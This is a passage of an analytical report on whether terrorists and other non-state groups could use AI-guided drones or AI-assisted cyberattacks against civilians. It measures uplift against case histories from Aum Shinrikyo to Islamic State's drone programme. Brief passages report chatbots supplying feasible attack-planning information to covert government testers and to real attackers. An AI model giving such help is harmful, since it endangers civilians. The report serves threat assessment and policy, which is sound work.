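# Terrorist and non-state use of AI for drone attacks and cyberattacks on civilians: the record and the plausibility

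## What an AI-assisted attack would require and how its plausibility is judged

Terrorist groups, insurgents, criminal gangs and lone attackers have used cheap drones and computer break-ins against civilians for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change both methods. Software can steer a drone or choose its target. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, can answer an attacker's questions. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps of a task by itself, can do some of the work of breaking into a network. The question is whether these attackers can use AI against civilians and how likely they are to do so.

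As of December 2026, the plausibility of an AI-assisted attack depends on the kind of attack. Attackers already use AI for planning, and Council on Foreign Relations experts cited in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) say the cases include deadly attacks on US soil. There is no publicly confirmed case of a non-state group killing civilians with a drone that chose its own target, though a government appears to have done so in July 2026. As of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, forecasts a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers and no surge of sophisticated attacks. That forecast looks reasonable for physical attacks but less so for cyberattacks,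 because AI can carry out the work of a cyberattack as well as explain how to do it.

### Attackers and civilian targets

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act as part of a government. Examples include terrorist groups, insurgent forces, criminal gangs and lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction from an organisation. Groups that a government arms, funds or partly directs also count if they are separate from its own forces. Hezbollah in Lebanon flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004, and the Houthis in Yemen, with Iranian technical support, built long-range drones that have hit Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, traces that history and then discusses domestic extremists.

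Attacks by state-backed groups are poor evidence of what a small group could do without that support. A Houthi strike, for example, reflects Iranian engineering as much as the Houthis' own abilities. Paterson and Khalil report a sharp rise over five years in domestic plots involving drones, but they also judge that domestic extremists will not be able to match battlefield-grade equipment. State and non-state attackers are harder to tell apart in cyberattacks, because intelligence services sometimes work under invented activist names.

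The laws of war treat any object that is not a military objective as civilian, along with people who take no part in the fighting. An object's status can change with its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Status is seldom in doubt away from a war zone, where crowds, places of worship, hospitals, airports, water works and power stations are all civilian. An insurgent drone attack on an army column is therefore different from the same group's attack on a market, although it may show what the group could do against civilians.

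### Degrees of drone autonomy

News reports apply both "AI drone" and "autonomous drone" to very different machines. These machines differ in whether a person or software steers them and whether a person or software chooses the target.

| Degree | Who or what steers | Who or what chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot, throughout the flight | The pilot |
| Pre-set route | Software, along a course that a person entered before launch | A person, before launch |
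| AI-assisted guidance | Software, for part or all of the flight | A person, who picks out the object for the software to follow or reach |
| Autonomous drone | Software | Software, with no person controlling the choice |

Diplomats have argued over the last row, choosing a target without a person. The law professor Aurel Sari calls this the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), because it separates such weapons from software that only advises a commander and from weapons that strike a target someone has already chosen. Choosing a target this way does not require modern AI. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match.

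Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations arms treaty, spent three years defining autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (2025) covered any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The experts revised the draft and adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries support the text.

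Before the adoption, the chair made two clarifications, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. The first was that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The second was that a system still counts as autonomous if people set only the class of target and leave the machine to find members of that class. That does not apply if people have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular military formation.

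The July 2026 attack shows how small the difference between AI-assisted guidance and autonomous targeting can be. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards a chosen site and that software had then picked the exact object to hit. Meduza adds that armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, which is AI-assisted guidance. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. The finding relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators, who belong to one side in the war, though reporters did see the wreckage of two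 similar drones.

A person chose the gas station, and a terrorist who has settled on a particular building or event has likewise already made the decision that full autonomy would hand to a machine. A remotely piloted drone can kill civilians without any AI, so the rarity of fully autonomous drones offers limited reassurance. The first thing AI changes is how much skill a pilot needs. Paterson and Khalil note that assisted navigation and object recognition reduce that skill, but that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. Expertise is then needed to build the system more than to fly the drone, and a terrorist group needs it only if nobody else has already built such a system.

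### Stolen data, dead office computers and stopped pumps

"Hackers attack water company" can describe three quite different events. In the mildest, intruders copy data such as customer records, emails and plans, but cause no physical damage and don't interrupt the water supply. The harm comes later through fraud, blackmail or exposure, and it can be serious for the people in the files.

Intruders may instead disable the office computers that handle bills, appointments, payroll and records by locking or erasing their data. People can get hurt even if the physical equipment is untouched. A hospital without its records postpones operations and sends ambulances elsewhere, and a company that no longer trusts its network may shut down its own plant as a precaution.

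Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. Most people imagine this equipment being disrupted when they hear of a cyberattack on infrastructure. Disrupting it is usually harder than the other two, because after getting into the network the intruder also has to understand the industrial process well enough to cause a particular effect. Staff with manual controls and separate safety equipment may then stop or reverse that effect. Reaching a control screen shows that an intruder had access, but it doesn't show that they could have poisoned a town or cut its power, and press accounts and attackers' boasts often ignore the difference.

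### What any attack needs

A drone attack and a cyberattack have little in common technically, but both require someone who wants to do harm and stays committed through weeks or months of preparation. Both also require money, materials, technical skill, some practice, secrecy from the police and from acquaintances who might report the plan, and a person who can carry on if something goes wrong during the attack. An organised group also needs trust and coordination. Attackers can't freely substitute one of these requirements for another. For example, a plot fails if a friend reports it, however skilled the plotter is.

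AI can help most with technical skill, but only with part of it. Some of that skill is information a person can read, such as how a system works or why a piece of code fails, and a chatbot can find it, tailor it to the user and answer follow-up questions. The rest is hands-on skill that people learn by trial and error, and a written answer conveys little of it. CSIS describes the help as a reduction in "informational friction" and says that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or logistical incompetence, which AI cannot remove.

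An attacker also needs money, materials, intent and secrecy. These are mostly not matters of information, but AI can affect them marginally. It can help raise money by making fraud more convincing, which CSIS expects to be its main contribution to terrorist finance, but it can't get an attacker materials that suppliers refuse to sell. Intent comes from the person, though a chatbot that agrees with their grievances at all hours may help sustain it. CSIS treats this as perhaps the most socially significant effect, while warning that most isolated people never become terrorists. AI can make secrecy easier by letting one person do what once took several, which leaves fewer accomplices to trust, but discussing a plan with a commercial chatbot puts it on a company's servers.

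In a physical attack, AI helps least with execution under stress. In a cyberattack, nearly the opposite is true, because the materials are mostly software, practice happens on a computer, and an AI agent can carry out steps that a human intruder would otherwise have to learn. The agent can't as easily supply knowledge of a particular plant and its machinery, so the difference between disabling an office network and disrupting operational technology matters a great deal to any forecast.

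As a rule of thumb, AI assistance matters when it supplies what an attacker lacks. A good chatbot might make a determined, well-funded person dangerous if they lacked only technical knowledge, but it would not help someone who lacked nerve or materials to overcome that problem. Much of the disagreement about AI and terrorism is over which of these cases is more common. Most groups also prefer methods they already know work. By CSIS's figures, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

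### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the means already available, such as web search. Most simply, it is the chance of success with AI minus the chance the same person would have had without it. Public discussion tends to leave out the chance without AI. A chatbot saves the attacker only a few minutes if it answers a question that the first page of a web search also answers. Uplift is larger when the attacker has nobody else to ask and the chatbot explains why an attempt keeps failing, which may determine whether the attacker succeeds.

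A clean way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, let one group use AI and the other only the web, and compare the results. Tests that look only at the AI's answers don't measure uplift. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the office's covert testers obtained feasible attack-planning information from four popular chatbots. This shows what a persistent user could get from the chatbots, but uplift also depends on what that user could have found without them.

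Uplift should be measured against what the attacker would otherwise use, which is not always web search. A member of an armed group may have an experienced colleague to ask, and a criminal may be able to buy ready-made hacking tools. A person who gives up on a drone attack may also carry out a knife attack instead, in which case the uplift to the drone plot overstates the added danger to the public. Uplift can be negative if the AI gives confident wrong answers or its records lead the police to the user. Any measured figure applies only to the model, task and kind of user tested, so a test that found no uplift in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

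A small uplift can still lead to substantial harm if many people are attempting crude attacks, because the slight improvements in each one's chances add up. CSIS therefore thinks modest gains matter most where lone actors are already a serious risk or a capable group is already attacking often.

### Possible, tried, likely

Whether an attack is possible, whether anyone has tried it and how likely it is are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence. The most common mistake in arguments about AI and terrorism is to treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

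Demonstrations and tests help show what is possible. So does the drone in Zaporizhzhia, though it shows only what a government at war can do. The ICRC rightly points out that other weapons have spread from armies to armed groups and that criminals or terrorists could use autonomous ones. That argument concerns where the technology may go and isn't evidence that any group has it.

Court records, forensic reports and investigators' findings show what people have tried. However, an accused person's plot remains alleged until a court has ruled, and a chatbot log in the case file proves that the person used AI, but not that the attack depended on it. Attackers can therefore have used AI to plan deadly attacks while getting almost no uplift from it. In March 2026 the chairman of the counterterrorism subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked Congress's auditors what is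 known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorism, and acknowledged in the letter that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood".

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to judge. It depends on how many people want to attack civilians, how many of them would choose this method over a simpler one, and how often those would get through every stage from intent to execution. Estimates of these numbers are hard to defend. A record without attacks is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly chance of some kind of attack were 26 percent, ten years would still pass without one about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the chance stays the same from year to year, which is a poor assumption for AI. The opposite mistake is to expect every attack that someone can describe in detail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released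 nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had looked into using a remote-controlled helicopter for its chemical and biological weapons, according to Paterson and Khalil, but its members carried out the subway attack on foot.

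## Attacks on infrastructure and crowds before AI assistance, 1995 to 2022

Non-state attackers killed people in crowds and cut power to towns long before chatbots could help them. Their success rate and methods are the baseline for estimating how much AI helps attackers. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot based on a large language model, on 30 November 2022, so nearly all attackers and plotters in this period had no such tool. No published evidence suggests that AI played a part in any of the cases below.

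### Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions and the Tokyo subway

Aum Shinrikyo is about the best historical test of what a group with both expertise and money can do. The cult grew out of a yoga studio and an alternative medicine shop, and its members included many scientists and engineers, according to CSIS. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought surplus Soviet military hardware. It also pursued nuclear weapons, lasers in space and machines for causing earthquakes. Scheu and Bleek's *Death Cult Drones, Maybe* describes some of these efforts as farcical.

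Members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack had killed 13 people by the end of 1996 and injured many more. Another victim, whom the attack left bedridden with severe brain damage, died in March 2020, so some counts give 13 deaths and others 14. The group also put considerable effort into a biological programme, but it harmed nobody.

The cult achieved even less with drones. In 1993 or 1994 it paid the equivalent of $36,000 for two remote-controlled helicopters. The seller was worried enough to alert the police but went ahead with the sale, and the police didn't follow up. Cult members then apparently crashed one into a tree and the other into the ground.

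Histories of drone terrorism often begin with the story of Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters, which is less well supported than it looks. Scheu and Bleek found dozens of publications that repeat it but only one solid source, a book by David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall. Two other sources, testimony to a US government symposium and a Senate staff statement, mention the helicopters but add nothing. About two thirds of the remaining publications cite works that themselves cite no solid source. The cult may well have bought and crashed the helicopters, but it is unclear how seriously it meant to use them as weapons.

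If the crashes happened as described, they also show that piloting skill was a barrier, one that has since fallen. Flying a model helicopter in the early 1990s took practice, whereas a modern consumer drone holds itself steady. Ordinary consumer electronics brought about that change years before generative AI.

The subway death toll fell short of Aum's ambitions, and people draw opposite lessons from this. Some are reassured that a rich organisation with trained scientists spent years on exotic weapons and killed fewer people than some lone attackers have killed with everyday equipment. Others worry because Aum did produce a nerve agent and use it on commuters, and a later attack could kill more. Scheu and Bleek leave the matter open, adding that it depends partly on how unusual Aum was. The case is at least strong evidence that a violent group needs more than technical knowledge to cause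 mass casualties. Aum had plenty of that knowledge, and the police repeatedly failed to act on warnings, an advantage few groups can expect.

### Rezwan Ferdaus and the undercover agents

In the next well-known drone case outside a war zone, Rezwan Ferdaus, an American from Ashland, Massachusetts, planned to fly remote-controlled model aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. He had a physics degree from Northeastern University, according to CBS News' *Mass. man sentenced in model airplane terror plot*. The people he took for al-Qaeda members were undercover employees of the FBI, which arrested him in September 2011. He pleaded guilty in July 2012, and a Boston court sentenced him that November to 17 years in prison and 10 years of supervised release.

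The agents played a large part in the plot. According to the Justice Department's *Ashland Man Who Plotted Attack on Pentagon And U.S. Capitol Pleads Guilty* (2012), Ferdaus drew up the plans, travelled to Washington to look at the buildings and ordered an aircraft. He asked the agents for explosives and guns. They delivered both, kept them under watch and arrested him soon afterwards. The government also said the explosives never endangered the public.

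The Ferdaus case raised a familiar dispute about sting operations, over whether the FBI caught a terrorist or helped to make one. The government's best evidence is that the agents told Ferdaus more than 25 times that he could back out, and each time he reaffirmed the plan. DW's *Pentagon bomb plotter jailed* (2012) quotes a prosecutor who called his actions "self-initiated, deliberate and dangerous". But the agents supplied the weapons. Ferdaus had also been making devices that he believed would kill American soldiers abroad, and the agents encouraged him by falsely saying that one had killed three. Ferdaus pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed these arguments, and SecurityWeek's *Would-be Pentagon Bomber Sentenced to 17 Years in Prison* noted that criticism of the FBI's role continued after the plea.

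The dispute over entrapment matters less for judging capability than what Ferdaus lacked. He had the intent, a scientific education, an aircraft and a detailed plan. A chatbot might have improved the plan, but he was missing explosives and helpers, and he got both from the FBI. The case therefore can't show whether he would have found a real supplier, or whether his aircraft would have reached the buildings and done much damage.

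### Metcalf and Moore County

Attacks on the power grid are a better guide to what people can do without help, because the attackers in the two best-known American cases did real damage and got away. Both cases involved substations, where a grid changes the voltage of electricity on its way to customers.

In April 2013 unknown attackers damaged a large substation at Metcalf, near San Jose, California. The industry publication Utility Dive reported that no customers lost power, and Marketplace (2023) explained that rerouted electricity had averted a major blackout. Marketplace put the damage at about $15 million. Repairs took 27 days, according to Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California in 2013*. A $250,000 reward led to no arrests. Pacific Gas & Electric, which owned the site, committed $100 million over three years to protecting its critical facilities.

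The attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 had nearly the reverse pattern. It cut power to 45,000 customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* (2023). A customer is a household or business account, so more than 45,000 people lost power. Duke Energy, the owner, repaired or replaced all the damaged equipment within four days, according to WYSU's *Duke Energy says it has completed repairs on N.C. power equipment* (2022).

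Karin Zoanelli, a resident with chronic lung disease, depended on an oxygen machine. She died after the blackout shut it off, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Four years later, investigators had made no arrests, according to WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026).

Repair costs were thus a poor guide to the harm. The damage at Metcalf was expensive and took weeks to fix, but nobody lost power. Someone died because of the Moore County outage, even though the equipment was back in service within days. The surrounding grid's spare capacity and who depends on the supply can matter more than how much equipment an attacker breaks, whether or not the attack uses AI.

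Nobody knows whether either attack was terrorism, because nobody knows who carried it out or why. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission at the time of Metcalf, called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the grid, but the FBI did not classify it as terrorism. Many people suspect right-wing extremists of the Moore County attack, without proof. On Christmas Day 2022, damage to four substations around Tacoma, Washington, cut power to some 30,000 customers. The authorities attributed it to two men who wanted cover for a burglary, which is a reason for some caution about the motives in the two earlier attacks.

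The motive was clear in a plot against five substations around Baltimore, which the Justice Department made public in February 2023. A federal jury convicted the neo-Nazi leader Brandon Russell of conspiracy, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Later plotters have considered using drones against similar targets.

Reported incidents on the grid have become more frequent, though most are trivial. The Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical attacks on the US grid in 2022, 77 percent more than the year before, but that total includes both vandalism and extremist sabotage. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), from WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, lists 220 physical security incidents in its region in 2024, up from 107 in 2023. That increase is misleading, because it came largely from one organisation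 that reported many more minor incidents. In a separate count by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the vast majority of events in 2024 were crimes that did not affect the grid, and far fewer than 1 percent were in the most serious class.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered mandatory physical security standards for critical transmission sites in March 2014. Less than two weeks after the Moore County attack, it ordered a review of whether those standards went far enough. AI could add little to an attacker's ability to cause a local blackout, because unidentified people caused one without it and have so far escaped arrest. This reasoning doesn't extend to a long blackout across a whole region, which neither attack came close to causing.

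### Nice

One of the deadliest attacks of the period was also one of the simplest. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd celebrating the national holiday on the seafront in Nice, in southern France. He killed 86 people and injured hundreds before police shot him dead. Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, claimed the attack, but investigators found no evidence that it had directed him. In December 2022 a Paris court convicted eight people in connection with the attack, on charges ranging from terrorist conspiracy to supplying weapons.

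The driver in Nice killed about six times as many people as Aum's nerve agent did in Tokyo, using a skill that most adults have. Nice was an extreme case, and most attackers who use vehicles kill far fewer people, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average truck or chemical attack. It still sets a demanding standard for claims about AI, because people can already kill civilians in a crowd without a drone or a chatbot. AI adds to the danger only if it makes possible attacks that are deadlier or harder to stop than the simple ones, or that more people can carry out.

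That standard can change, however. Many cities have since put barriers around crowded places, and when a defence blocks one method, attackers have a reason to look for others. Some will give up or fail, so not every attack prevented may reappear in another form.

### Why terrorists usually keep to proven tools

Most attackers use familiar weapons. The CSIS figure of more than 80 percent for guns and bombs fits this long-standing pattern, which CSIS explains mainly by the consequences of failure. A new type of bomb that does not go off wastes scarce money and time and embarrasses the group. Failed operations can also expose the group's network, deprive it of a safe haven or invite retaliation. Testing would reduce the risk of failure, but the more a group experiments, the more chances it gives informers and surveillance to find it. Few groups have elite engineers, and familiar weapons already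 produce enough fear and publicity.

The 80 percent figure counts attacks, not deaths, so a single attack as deadly as the one in Nice barely changes it. It also classifies attacks by weapon, not by how the weapon reached its target, so a grenade dropped from a drone still counts as a bombing. The figure is good evidence that attackers seldom invent new weapons, but much weaker evidence that they won't find new ways to deliver old ones.

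Two lists of criteria for predicting which tools terrorists will choose are often cited. In 2007, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published nine criteria whose initials spell MURDEROUS. They drew on situational crime prevention, which explains crime by the opportunities and obstacles an offender meets. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin listed ten criteria in *Power to the People* (2020), which covers violent non-state groups in general. The two lists overlap a good deal.

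| Clarke and Newman | Closest match in Cronin's list |
|---|---|
| Multi-purpose | Multi-use |
| Undetectable | Concealable |
| Removable (easy to carry) | Transportable |
| Destructive | Effective |
| Enjoyable (attackers like using it) | None |
| Reliable | Mature |
| Obtainable | Accessible, cheap, commercially available |
| Uncomplicated | Simple to use |
| Safe (for the user) | None |
| None | Customisable |

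The factors on these lists explain much of the record. Guns do well on nearly every one. Aum's helicopters were obtainable, but they were expensive, hard to fly and, in the cult's hands, unreliable. Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, surveyed his targets with a drone beforehand, as Paterson and Khalil note, but used guns for the killing. He used the new technology for a task where failure would have done little to set him back.

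Nobody has empirically validated either framework, though. Neither one assigns weights to its criteria, so an analyst who already knows which technologies terrorists adopted can always emphasize the criteria that fit. It isn't clear, for example, how a cheap, simple weapon that isn't very destructive should rank against an expensive, complex one that is. A proper test would have to score technologies before terrorists adopted or ignored them, then compare the scores with what terrorists chose.

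Taken at face value, Cronin's criteria would predict that violent groups adopt consumer drones, which are cheap, commercially available, customisable and increasingly simple to use. Chatbots are even easier to obtain, but they are less reliable and, because companies keep records, less safe for the user. A fully autonomous drone would fail most of the criteria if a group had to develop it, but might meet them if the group could buy it ready-made. The preference for proven tools therefore tends to delay the use of a new technology rather than prevent it, and the delay may be short if armies or companies prove the technology first.

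The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the most important counterexample, because al-Qaeda used known methods in a way that hardly anyone had prepared for. Hijacking was decades old; Paterson and Khalil trace it to Peruvian revolutionaries in 1931. Suicide attacks were also decades old, and included those of the Japanese pilots who crashed their planes into ships in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda combined the two and killed nearly 3,000 people. A checklist that rates one tool at a time would leave out such a combination, and a forecast based on how often each method had been used would have missed the deadliest terrorist attack on record.

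The September 11 attacks took 19 hijackers, flight training, money and an organisation that kept the plan secret. A lone attacker with the same idea would have had none of these. Al-Qaeda failed when it tried something technically new. It put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. Islamic State later had more success by adapting consumer drones, which anyone could buy.

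## Islamic State's drones and the first warnings about autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2021

Islamic State first used consumer drones for their cameras. In 2014 it flew one over Tabqa, a large Syrian air base, before capturing it, and aerial footage soon became a regular part of its propaganda. In 2017 it was dropping small bombs from the same kind of drone dozens of times a month. Human pilots flew these drones and chose the targets, and none of the main studies of the programme describes any use of AI. The programme is still one of the best-documented cases of a terrorist group turning a cheap consumer product into a weapon.

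### From filming to bombing

Some of the best evidence comes from 21 Islamic State documents that Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi army unit, obtained from a building the group had used in Mosul. They appear to date from 2015. *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (2017), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, describes purchase requests, receipts, permission slips and two completed flight reports. The reports used a standard form on which the pilot ticked the type of mission, and two of the six options were attacks. Both completed reports recorded training flights, in different Iraqi provinces.

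Islamic State was therefore planning for armed drones about a year before one killed anybody. It also had a permanent unit for this work, under the committee that ran its weapons manufacturing. The researchers warn that the 21 documents are probably a tiny fraction of what existed, but the group's use of a four-page form suggests that it flew drones regularly.

The first deaths came in October 2016, when a bomb hidden in a downed drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group released a video of its drones dropping munitions, and the attacks multiplied. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that they peaked that spring, during the battle for Mosul, at 60 to more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. The head of US special operations recalled that 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period and nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

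Nobody has a reliable total of Islamic State's drone attacks. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, counted 257 up to the end of 2023, but at even the lower of Rassler's rates, the group would have carried out nearly that many in four months. One likely reason is that Haugstvedt drew partly on a collection by Nick Waters, an analyst at the investigative group Bellingcat, who had found 208 strikes in Islamic State propaganda from 2017. Islamic State published only its hits, so many of its misses are probably absent from the count, and the data make its drone attacks look rarer and more accurate than they were.

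### What the programme needed

Rassler argues that the programme could grow so large partly because the engineering was simple and because the group controlled cities and military bases, which gave it factories, machinery and explosives. The group also had a steady supply of parts. Its buyers dealt with at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and one network ran through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. An air strike killed one of the brothers in Syria in December 2015, and police arrested associates in Britain and Bangladesh within days. The bombing campaign peaked more than a year later, so the group evidently had other suppliers or enough stock.

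According to captured files, the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon launched a $700 million programme to counter small drones. It is unfair to use figures like these, as people often do, to show how cheaply terrorists can trouble a rich country. The American money was also meant for defence against other groups and governments, and the equipment figure excludes workshops, wages and the cost of holding a city. A lone attacker could have bought the same drone in a shop, but would have had no pilot school, spare aircraft or captured explosives.

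### Casualties and propaganda

Rassler reports that military officials believed the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people and injured dozens. A later account, *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020), reports more than 100 Iraqi soldiers killed or wounded and at least 56 vehicles destroyed. At the time of writing, the drones had not directly killed any American soldier.

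These figures probably understate the harm to civilians. In February 2017 a surgeon at one Mosul hospital told Middle East Eye that at least 10 people wounded by drones were arriving every day. The outlet reported that medics had treated hundreds of civilians with such injuries in a fortnight. If that is even roughly right, "dozens" is far too low. Most of the wounds were not fatal, because the bombs were small. But doctors in a makeshift hospital can mistake a mortar wound for a drone wound, and nobody seems to have kept a systematic record.

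Some of the civilian injuries were deliberate. In early November 2016 Islamic State announced over loudspeakers that people in the districts the Iraqi army had retaken were legitimate targets, and then it shelled, bombed and shot at them. The *Report on the Protection of Civilians* by the United Nations mission in Iraq (UNAMI) lists armed drones among the weapons the group introduced during this campaign. The drones added to the killing of civilians, which the group carried out mainly by other means.

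Drone attacks by non-state groups elsewhere have also killed few people on average. Haugstvedt recorded 1,122 attacks worldwide between 2006 and 2023, more than half by groups with ties to Iran, such as the Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas. In the 623 cases with a known death toll, 494 people died, or 0.79 per attack. Two attacks on military sites, in which the attackers also fired missiles, account for about 200 of those deaths. Without those two attacks, the average falls below 0.5.

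About half of the 1,122 attacks were on military targets, and Haugstvedt concludes that these groups do not generally use drones to seek mass casualties. That conclusion is reasonable for the wars in his data but a poor guide to what a lone extremist would do in a peaceful city, because a group fighting an army has an obvious reason to aim at soldiers and the extremist does not.

Islamic State may have gained more from its drones as cameras than as bombers. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage (2020), in *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda*, examined 19,749 propaganda pictures from October 2016 to December 2018 and found 524 that concerned drones. Just over half of those showed drone strikes. Another 160 were aerial shots of suicide car bombings, often with the bomber's portrait added. Every strike picture showed a hit, though craters beside some targets indicated that earlier strikes had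 missed. The two scholars argue that the drones had limited military value and that the group mainly wanted to look like a state with an air force.

That argument can go too far. In October 2017 one drone blew up a Syrian army ammunition depot in a stadium in Deir ez-Zor, which was a serious loss. The study also relies on propaganda, which is good evidence of how the group wanted to look but much weaker evidence of what its drones did in battle, as the two scholars acknowledge. Even so, The Soufan Center, a security research group, seems about right in judging that the drones were alarming but far from the "game-changer" described in headlines.

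### Why it faded

US-backed fighters reported only seven drone sightings in Iraq and Syria in September 2017, according to *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017). American aircraft had bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools all summer, and had killed eight commanders who ran the drone supply. Soldiers had learned to watch for drones, and some had equipment to stop them. The largest manufacturer had also programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, though Rassler doubts that this stopped determined users.

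Brown and colleagues give much of the credit to a US Army unit that had been experimenting with armed consumer drones since 2008, years before it faced any in battle. All three had worked for or advised the unit and wrote as the Army prepared to close it, so they had a reason to present its record favourably. Their main evidence is that American troops suffered far less than Iraqi troops facing the same drones. But American units also had more of every other resource, and Iraqi soldiers did most of the street fighting. Brown and colleagues also say that Islamic State could not sustain its drone programme after losing its territory, and that groups making improvised weapons cannot easily replace skilled builders.

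Islamic State's loss of territory ended the mass production. Rassler predicted in 2018 that other kinds of groups in other regions would copy the bomb-dropping drones, and that somebody would use them against civilians in the West. The first prediction came true. Haugstvedt's data include 22 attacks in Mexico, linked to the drug cartels, and 27 in Myanmar, mostly by rebels against the military government. The second has come true only in part. Extremists in the West have plotted such attacks, but the cases that Paterson and Khalil list up to March 2026 are arrests and failed attempts, with nobody killed by a drone.

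In February 2017 US officials were less worried about troops than about future attacks on civilians, and Bangor Daily News' *Use of weaponized drones by ISIS spurs terrorism fears* (2017) noted that militants had long discussed using drones to deliver nerve agents. Islamic State pursued chemical weapons and drones at the same time, but *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, found no evidence that it tried to combine them. The study also found no evidence that any non-state group had seriously attempted to deliver a weapon of mass destruction by drone.

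### Caracas, Gatwick and Baghdad

On 4 August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was giving a speech. The attackers failed to kill Maduro, who was unhurt, but they got weapons close to one of the most heavily guarded people in the country. The government reported seven injured soldiers, and live television showed troops breaking ranks and running.

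The Venezuelan government blamed Colombia and its own opponents, while a little-known group claimed responsibility. Some people at first suspected a gas explosion or a staged event. Paterson and Khalil link the attack to defectors from the Venezuelan military. A Venezuelan court convicted more than a dozen people in 2022, but the country's courts are not independent of the government that the attackers were trying to overthrow, so the verdicts are weaker evidence than an independent court's would be. No published evidence suggests that AI had any part in the attack.

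Reports of drones near the runway stopped flights at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, for much of three days just before Christmas 2018 and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The incident involved no weapon. Police arrested a couple, released them without charge and later settled their legal claim for about £200,000, most of which covered legal costs. They closed the investigation in 2019 without a suspect. They had more than 100 sightings from witnesses they considered credible, but no verified photograph of any reported drone, and the chief constable accepted that some people might have seen the police's own drones.

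Gatwick is good evidence of how much damage the belief in a drone can do, because an airport has to stop flights whether or not the reports are correct. It is weaker evidence of how much damage an unarmed drone can do, though Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage treat it as proof of that. Causing the disruption took little skill, or none if there was no drone. No one has established a terrorist motive, so Gatwick belongs in a list of vulnerabilities, not in a count of terrorist attacks.

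Early on 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in Baghdad's fortified government district. Iraqi officials said guards had shot down two of three drones. The third wounded several of al-Kadhimi's guards, but he escaped serious injury. Paterson and Khalil point out that the drones bypassed the security on the ground. No group claimed the attack. Suspicion fell on Iranian-backed militias, whose political allies had just lost seats in an election. The evidence officials made public did not prove who had sent the drones or suggest that AI had guided them.

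The attackers in the two assassination attempts had military experience or, probably, the backing of a militia, and both attempts missed their targets. A drone that explodes a few metres from a guarded politician may leave him unhurt, but the same error over a packed crowd could still kill. These failures are therefore less reassuring about attacks on the public than about attacks on politicians.

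### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

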